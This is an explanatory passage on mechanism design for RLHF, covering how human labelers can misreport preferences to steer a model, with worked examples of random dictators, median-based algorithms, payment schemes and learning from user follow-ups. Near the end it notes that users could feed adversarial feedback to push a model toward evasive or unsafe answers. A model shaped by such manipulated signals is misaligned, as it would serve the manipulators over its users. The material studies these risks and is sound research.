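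In a larger example, the limit holds again for lotteries that use only rankings. Each of the five labelers has 100 favorites of almost equal value, exactly one of which all five share. One labeler's ranking doesn't show which favorite is shared. A mixture of rules that consult one labeler and fixed-pair rules therefore selects the shared favorite at most 1% of the time for at least one arrangement of the answers, so the average reward is at most about 0.21. With more favorites, this upper bound approaches 1/5.

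That still leaves lotteries that also respond to the strength of preferences, which Bradley-Terry data reveal. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say that fully characterizing strategyproof lotteries for voters whose preferences have strengths as well as an order is a long-standing open problem. The March proof therefore has a gap for such lotteries, although the published abstract states the limit for every strategyproof RLHF algorithm.

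### What a random dictator guarantees

If rewards are never negative, a random dictator achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare in expectation, so the limit cannot be lower. Each labeler has a 1/k chance of being the dictator. The labeler who is chosen gets at least as much as under the best policy for the group, and the others get at least 0, so each labeler's expected reward is at least 1/k of what the best policy would have given them.

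With 1,000 labelers, that is a guarantee of 0.1%. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness, using an algorithm based on medians.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that even the weak guarantee disappears when rewards can be negative. Suppose one labeler gets 1 from a yes and −1 from a no, while four others care less and each get −0.2 from a yes and 0.2 from a no. Yes is better overall, with an average reward of 0.04. A random dictator rule, which lets a labeler picked at random decide, chooses no four times out of five. Its expected average reward is −0.024, which is worse than the 0 expected from flipping a coin.

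### Voting on pairs of responses

The same 2026 paper describes strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship. In its setting, a deployed model only chooses between two given responses, and a person's welfare is the average over all these choices. Ariel Procaccia, one of the paper's authors, spoke at Kleine Buening's 2024 workshop.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developers can then hold a separate vote on each choice, using a simple majority or any other rule in which an extra vote for a response never counts against it. A false vote can only move the result of that one choice away from the response the labeler prefers, and it doesn't affect the other choices. In the example with five favorites and one compromise, the compromise would beat each favorite by four votes to one.

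This avoids the 1/k proof because that proof needs at least three possible answers to the same prompt. A chatbot writing a reply has far more than two options. With three answers, majority preferences can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and any method of breaking the cycle can give somebody a reason to lie. Voting also ignores strength of preference, so the majority's "no" wins in the yes-or-no case above.

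Strength of preference also makes ordinary RLHF open to manipulation in this setting. When developers pool everyone's labels, a labeler always gains by exaggerating, as labeler 1 did by choosing b 68% of the time instead of 56%, unless they already pick their preferred response every time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if all labelers exaggerate as much as possible, ordinary RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, so the damage is no greater than under that rule. This result assumes that the training comparisons resemble the choices the model will later face, and that each labeler supplies a fixed share of the labels for every comparison.

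To measure this loss on real preferences, the researchers fitted linear reward functions to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. On all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare, because the extreme conflicts behind the worst case did not occur. This is the best evidence that 1/k is a poor guide to typical losses. However, the researchers calculated the outcomes from fitted preferences and did not test strategic behavior, so the results don't show how labelers behave when they have something to gain.

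### Charging labelers for their influence

The 1/k limit also assumes no payments. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports its size and a reward function. The company then maximizes the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

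Without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting its preferences. For example, a group that places some value on every response can understate the value of the one it likes least. Sun and colleagues remove this incentive by charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others. They adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, a standard tool from auction theory.

In the first two-labeler example, the charge makes lying a net loss for labeler 1, if we leave out the penalty term and treat rewards as money. Without labeler 1, the company would choose a, which gives labeler 2 a reward of 0.5. If labeler 1 lies and gets b, labeler 2 receives 0, so labeler 1 gains 0.25 but owes 0.5. If labeler 1 is honest, the company still chooses a and labeler 1 pays nothing.

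Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In a second task, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. The candidate models were blends of models trained separately for each goal. The simulated groups lied in two ways, by overstating their size or by exaggerating how much their preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies gave the lying group a model it liked better, but once the researchers subtracted the charge, honesty gave the best result in every case. No human labelers took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would tell these lies.

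Labelers are normally paid, but a developer could charge them by subtracting the charge from a flat fee. The bigger difficulty is that the method measures everyone's preferences in money. A company can probably say what a better model is worth to it, but it is less clear what a labeler would pay to change a chatbot's answers about abortion. A wealthy labeler could also afford more influence than a poor one.

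Calculating the charges also takes a lot of computation, since each one requires training another model without the group being charged. Using models saved during the main training run avoids this extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the company might then have to pay some of the groups.

### Labelers who save effort or have no settled view

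Many paid labelers have no stake in how the chatbot turns out. In the strategyproofness model, they have no reason to lie, but also no reason to read the answers instead of clicking at random. The model leaves out the effort that careful labeling takes.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model labelers who choose how much effort to make as well as whether to tell the truth. They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have and suggest one, Acyclic Peer Agreement, that they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. If it rewards labelers for agreeing with one another, as its name suggests, it will have to avoid penalizing people who sincerely hold minority views, since those are the people whose preferences matter most in Kleine Buening's setting.

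Other labelers may try hard and still have no stable preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common for questions about values. They examined two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, and in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, a collection of prompts rated for harmfulness. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

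The Bradley-Terry formula can handle inconsistency that varies randomly around a stable preference. In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Careless reading is an obvious alternative explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. This partly answers the objection, but three very different scores for a greeting still look more like carelessness than uncertainty about values. Consistency also doesn't show that an annotator is right, since giving every prompt 100 points would be consistent too.

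If some labelers have no stable preferences, the model has no true weights for them, so it is unclear what would count as a lie or which policy would be best for the group. Removing inconsistent labelers could favor strategic ones. In the first two-labeler example, labeler 1 chooses b 56% of the time when honest and 68% when lying, so a consistency filter would be more likely to keep a labeler who lies.

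## The pessimistic median algorithm and later work on learning from users

The algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, treats labelers' weights the way the middle-report rule treats thermostat settings. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable.) The March version of the paper describes these steps:

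1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, draw a *confidence set*, a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labeler's answers.
3. Pick one point from every labeler's region and take the median separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under whichever candidate is worst for it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

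The last step, the pessimistic one, steers the algorithm away from policies that look good only because there is little data on them.

### Why each feature must be adjustable on its own

Each policy's outputs have certain average feature values, and the paper's guarantees rely on the assumption that the achievable averages form a box (a *hyperrectangle*). If each average can range from −1 to 1, for example, every combination of values in that range must be achievable by some policy.

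When the possible feature values form a box, the best policy for given weights sets a feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to −1 if its weight is negative. Each feature becomes a separate yes-or-no question, and with an odd number of labelers, the sign of the median weight is the majority's answer. A labeler who lies about a sign can only move that feature away from the value they prefer.

This is how the algorithm escapes the proof of the 1/k limit. In that proof every answer has a feature of its own, so a policy that gives one answer more often must give the others less often, and the achievable averages do not form a box. Without the box, a labeler can manipulate the median even when there are only two answers:

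| | Reward for answer A | Reward for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labeler 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With honest reports, B wins. If labeler 1 claims that B is worth 0, the median for B drops to 0.4, A wins, and labeler 1 gains 0.4.

The assumption is hard to satisfy for a chatbot because many qualities of an answer trade off against each other. For example, no policy can make its answers both as short and as thorough as possible.

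### An example with three labelers

Suppose there are two features, each between −1 and 1, and the algorithm knows exactly what weights the labelers report.

| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Reward from policy (−1, 1) | Reward from policy (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Labeler 3 | −4 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
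| Median | 1 | 1 | | |

An algorithm that maximizes the average reward chooses (−1, 1). Labeler 2 can change that by claiming a weight of 4 on the first feature, which raises that feature's total weight from −1 to 1. The algorithm then chooses (1, 1), and labeler 2's reward rises from −1 to 3.

The median algorithm chooses (1, 1) from honest reports, and nobody can gain by lying. Labeler 3 wants the first feature to be −1, but the other two reports are 1 and 2, so the median stays between them whatever labeler 3 reports. Labeler 1 likewise cannot change the second feature.

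However, removing the incentive to lie reduces total welfare here from 2 to 0, the same as after labeler 2's successful lie. Other strategyproof algorithms have a similar problem. If there is only one feature, everyone with a positive weight wants it as high as possible. An algorithm that set it higher for a reported weight of 2 than for a weight of 1 would give someone whose weight is 1 a reason to report 2. A strategyproof algorithm therefore cannot account for strength of preference in this case, and a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones.

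The protection also covers only labelers who lie alone. Suppose labelers 1 and 3 coordinate their lies, with labeler 1 reporting a negative weight on the first feature and labeler 3 reporting a negative weight on the second. The median algorithm then chooses (−1, −1). Labeler 3's reward rises from −3 to 3, while labeler 1's stays at 0.

### How much a labeler can still gain

With a limited number of comparisons, a labeler can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a labeler's weight on a feature decides the median, the true weight is 0.1, and the confidence range runs from −0.2 to 0.4. Any setting other than 0 might lower the reward, so the pessimistic algorithm leaves the feature at 0. If the labeler answers as though the weight were 1, the whole range is positive, the algorithm sets the feature to 1, and the labeler gains 0.1.

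The gain is small because only someone who cares little about the feature needs the lie. With a range 0.6 wide that contains the true weight, a labeler whose weight is above 0.6 is safe without exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, labeler i can gain at most an amount of the order of

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

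The number κᵢ measures coverage, with higher values meaning worse coverage. Suppose the two answers in each pair always differ by 1 in both accuracy and length, and the longer answer is the more accurate one in 99 pairs out of 100. We can then estimate well from the labels how much a labeler values accuracy and length together, but only poorly how much they value each one separately. By the paper's formula, κᵢ is about 1 for a policy that gives long, accurate answers and about 10 for one that gives short, accurate answers. Evaluating the second policy as precisely as the first would take 100 times as many comparisons.

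κᵢ is the worst such number over all policies, so here it is 10. Strategyproofness has to hold whatever the other labelers report, and their reports could lead the algorithm to any policy, including a poorly covered one. For honesty to be merely an approximate equilibrium, it is enough to cover the policy that results when everyone is honest.

These formulas leave out a constant that can be large. It includes a factor of about 5 if rewards never exceed 1 in size, but about 150 if they can reach 5. When a labeler picks the same answer nearly every time, it is hard to tell from the labels how strong the preference is.

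### How much welfare the median loses

The second guarantee compares the algorithm's average welfare with that of the best policy. Without constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\kappa^*$$

where κ\* is the coverage number of the best policy in the data of the labeler who covers it worst. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and the second is the cost of estimating the weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound for labelers who exaggerate without changing any signs, since exaggeration only makes the signs clearer.

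Because of the factor k, keeping the second term small requires a very large number of comparisons. If the number of labelers rises tenfold, each labeler must make 100 times as many comparisons to stop the term from growing. With 100 labelers, 10 features and κ\* = 1, reducing the term to 0.1 takes ten million comparisons per labeler.

This requirement probably comes from the proof, not the algorithm. If no labeler's estimated weight on a feature is off by more than 0.1, the median can't be off by more than 0.1 either, however many labelers there are. The March proof instead adds up the errors of all k labelers.

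The same step of the proof has a gap because it assumes that good coverage of the best policy is enough. In the example with length and accuracy, the algorithm may take the median weight on accuracy from one labeler and the median weight on length from another. It estimates the sum of each labeler's two weights well, but the sum of this mixed pair can be far off. Bounding the error for each feature separately would fix the gap and remove the factor k, but it requires comparisons that distinguish the features.

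### Does it converge to the best policy?

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converges to the best policy as labelers and comparisons increase. The three-labeler example contradicts this. If 3,000 labelers are split equally among the three types, the median weights are still (1, 1) and the average weights are still (−1/3, 1/3). The algorithm still chooses (1, 1), which gives an average reward of 0, although (−1, 1) would give 2/3. Adding more labelers in the same proportions does not change this result. More comparisons do not help either, because the loss remains even if the algorithm knows every weight exactly.

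The error is in a lemma about labelers drawn at random from a population whose weights rarely take extreme values. The lemma states that their median weight approaches their average weight as the sample grows. But the sample median approaches the population's median, which can differ from its average. The proof works only if fewer than half of the labelers have weights well above the average, and in the example, two-thirds of them have a weight on the first feature that exceeds the average by at least 4/3.

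The claim does hold if the median and average weights have the same sign for every feature. A symmetric population would ensure this as long as no average is zero. The March version says only that the weights are "sampled" from a ball of possible values. If the sampling is uniform, the population is symmetric, but the average weights shrink toward zero as the number of labelers grows. The welfare at stake shrinks as fast as the first term of the bound, so the guarantee is empty.

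In the NeurIPS abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the convergence claim and make it conditional on "appropriate policy coverage assumptions", but they do not mention symmetry. Better coverage does not solve the problem. The March version has no experiments, and the published abstract mentions none.

### Capping a group's influence

A weaker protection limits what labelers can achieve by lying, though lying may still benefit them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides labelers into groups by their favorite answer. If a group misreports, the probability that the policy gives its favorite must not exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where w is the group's share of the population and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. With γ₁ = 1, a group of 20% can raise its favorite's probability to at most 20%. With γ₁ = 0.5, the limit is 60%.

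People can still gain by lying under this rule. For example, a group of 20% whose favorite would appear 5% of the time if they reported honestly might raise that to 20% by lying. Kim and colleagues note that their condition does not limit an individual's incentive to misreport, but it does apply to a whole group that lies together, which strategyproofness does not cover.

A random dictator satisfies the condition with γ₁ = 1, but an algorithm given only pooled comparisons cannot reproduce it. If half the labelers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although the favorites are different. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy close to proportional for those sizes. They test the method on recommendation tasks and language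 models.

### A game between two policies

At ETH Zurich, Kleine Buening also worked on preferences that no single reward function can represent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) addresses them with a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The players are two policies rather than people. The Leader gives an answer, and the Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer.

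The simplest case is a cycle of majority preferences, known as a Condorcet cycle. Suppose 40% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

Ordinary RLHF fits a single ranking to these preferences, and the result depends on which pairs the labelers happened to compare. It picks A if nobody compared A with C, but B if all pairs appear equally often. *Nash learning from human feedback*, an earlier alternative, looks for a mixture of answers that no other policy beats on average. Here it gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so the same question can get different answers.

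In the Stackelberg game, the Follower always has a reply that most people prefer:

| Leader's answer | Follower's reply | Labelers who prefer the Leader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
| B | A | 35% |
| C | B | 25% |

The Leader chooses A, the answer that loses by the smallest margin. Randomizing would not help the Leader, since the Follower sees the actual answer before replying. A user who dislikes A can ask for another answer and get C, and then B, so everyone sees their favorite within three tries. Repeated draws from the Nash mixture would take almost seven tries on average to produce all three.

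In experiments with language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Pásztor and colleagues found that the Follower consistently outperformed the RLHF and Nash methods, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with. The paper, accepted at ICLR 2026, does not deal with labelers who lie. Both policies learn from reported preferences, so false reports would change which answers they favor.

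### Learning from what users write next

Chatbot users reveal preferences without comparing answers, for example when they complain or ask for a shorter version. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models directly on these follow-up messages. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), needs no labels or separate reward function.

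Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. SDPO shows the same model the original question again, this time together with the complaint. The model does not write a new answer. Instead, SDPO calculates how probable each word of the old answer is now that the model has seen the complaint. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For each token yᵢ, the learning signal is

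$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where π is the model's probability, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, and y with the subscript "<i" is the part of the answer before that token. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 50% to 5%, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely in similar conversations. A positive signal makes it more likely. The model thus learns to answer from the start as it would have with the user's reaction in view.

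The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The main experiments used WildFeedback, which consists of about 3% of these conversations, selected because users gave some sign of feedback in them. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-up messages. For one model, they repeated the training with 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Higher scores are better in every row.

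| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after (selected) | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after (selected) | Qwen3-8B after (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (math and coding) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
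| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

With selected conversations, the only clear decline was the smaller model's 1.2-point loss on the math and coding test. With random conversations, the larger model lost 0.6 points on the same test. On every test, two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, either stayed level or improved by less than 2 points. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers.

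SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. The same language model simulated the user and judged the results, so the test shows that SDPO can learn a consistent simulated taste, but real users are less consistent.

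Unrelated follow-ups seem to do little harm. When a user responded to a draft email by asking for the product of 27 and 4, the signal was close to zero for every token. A user with an agenda may do more harm because their follow-ups would be relevant. For example, a football fan could complain whenever an answer left out their favorite club. Training a personal copy of the model on these complaints would affect only the fan, but training a shared model on them could change other people's answers. SDPO does not estimate separate weights for each user, so it has no per-user estimates from which to take a median.

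Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers and steer a model toward unsafe behavior over time, and that SDPO "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's follow-up, so that the model interprets the feedback in light of those principles. Their experiments do not test this against users who try to mislead the model.
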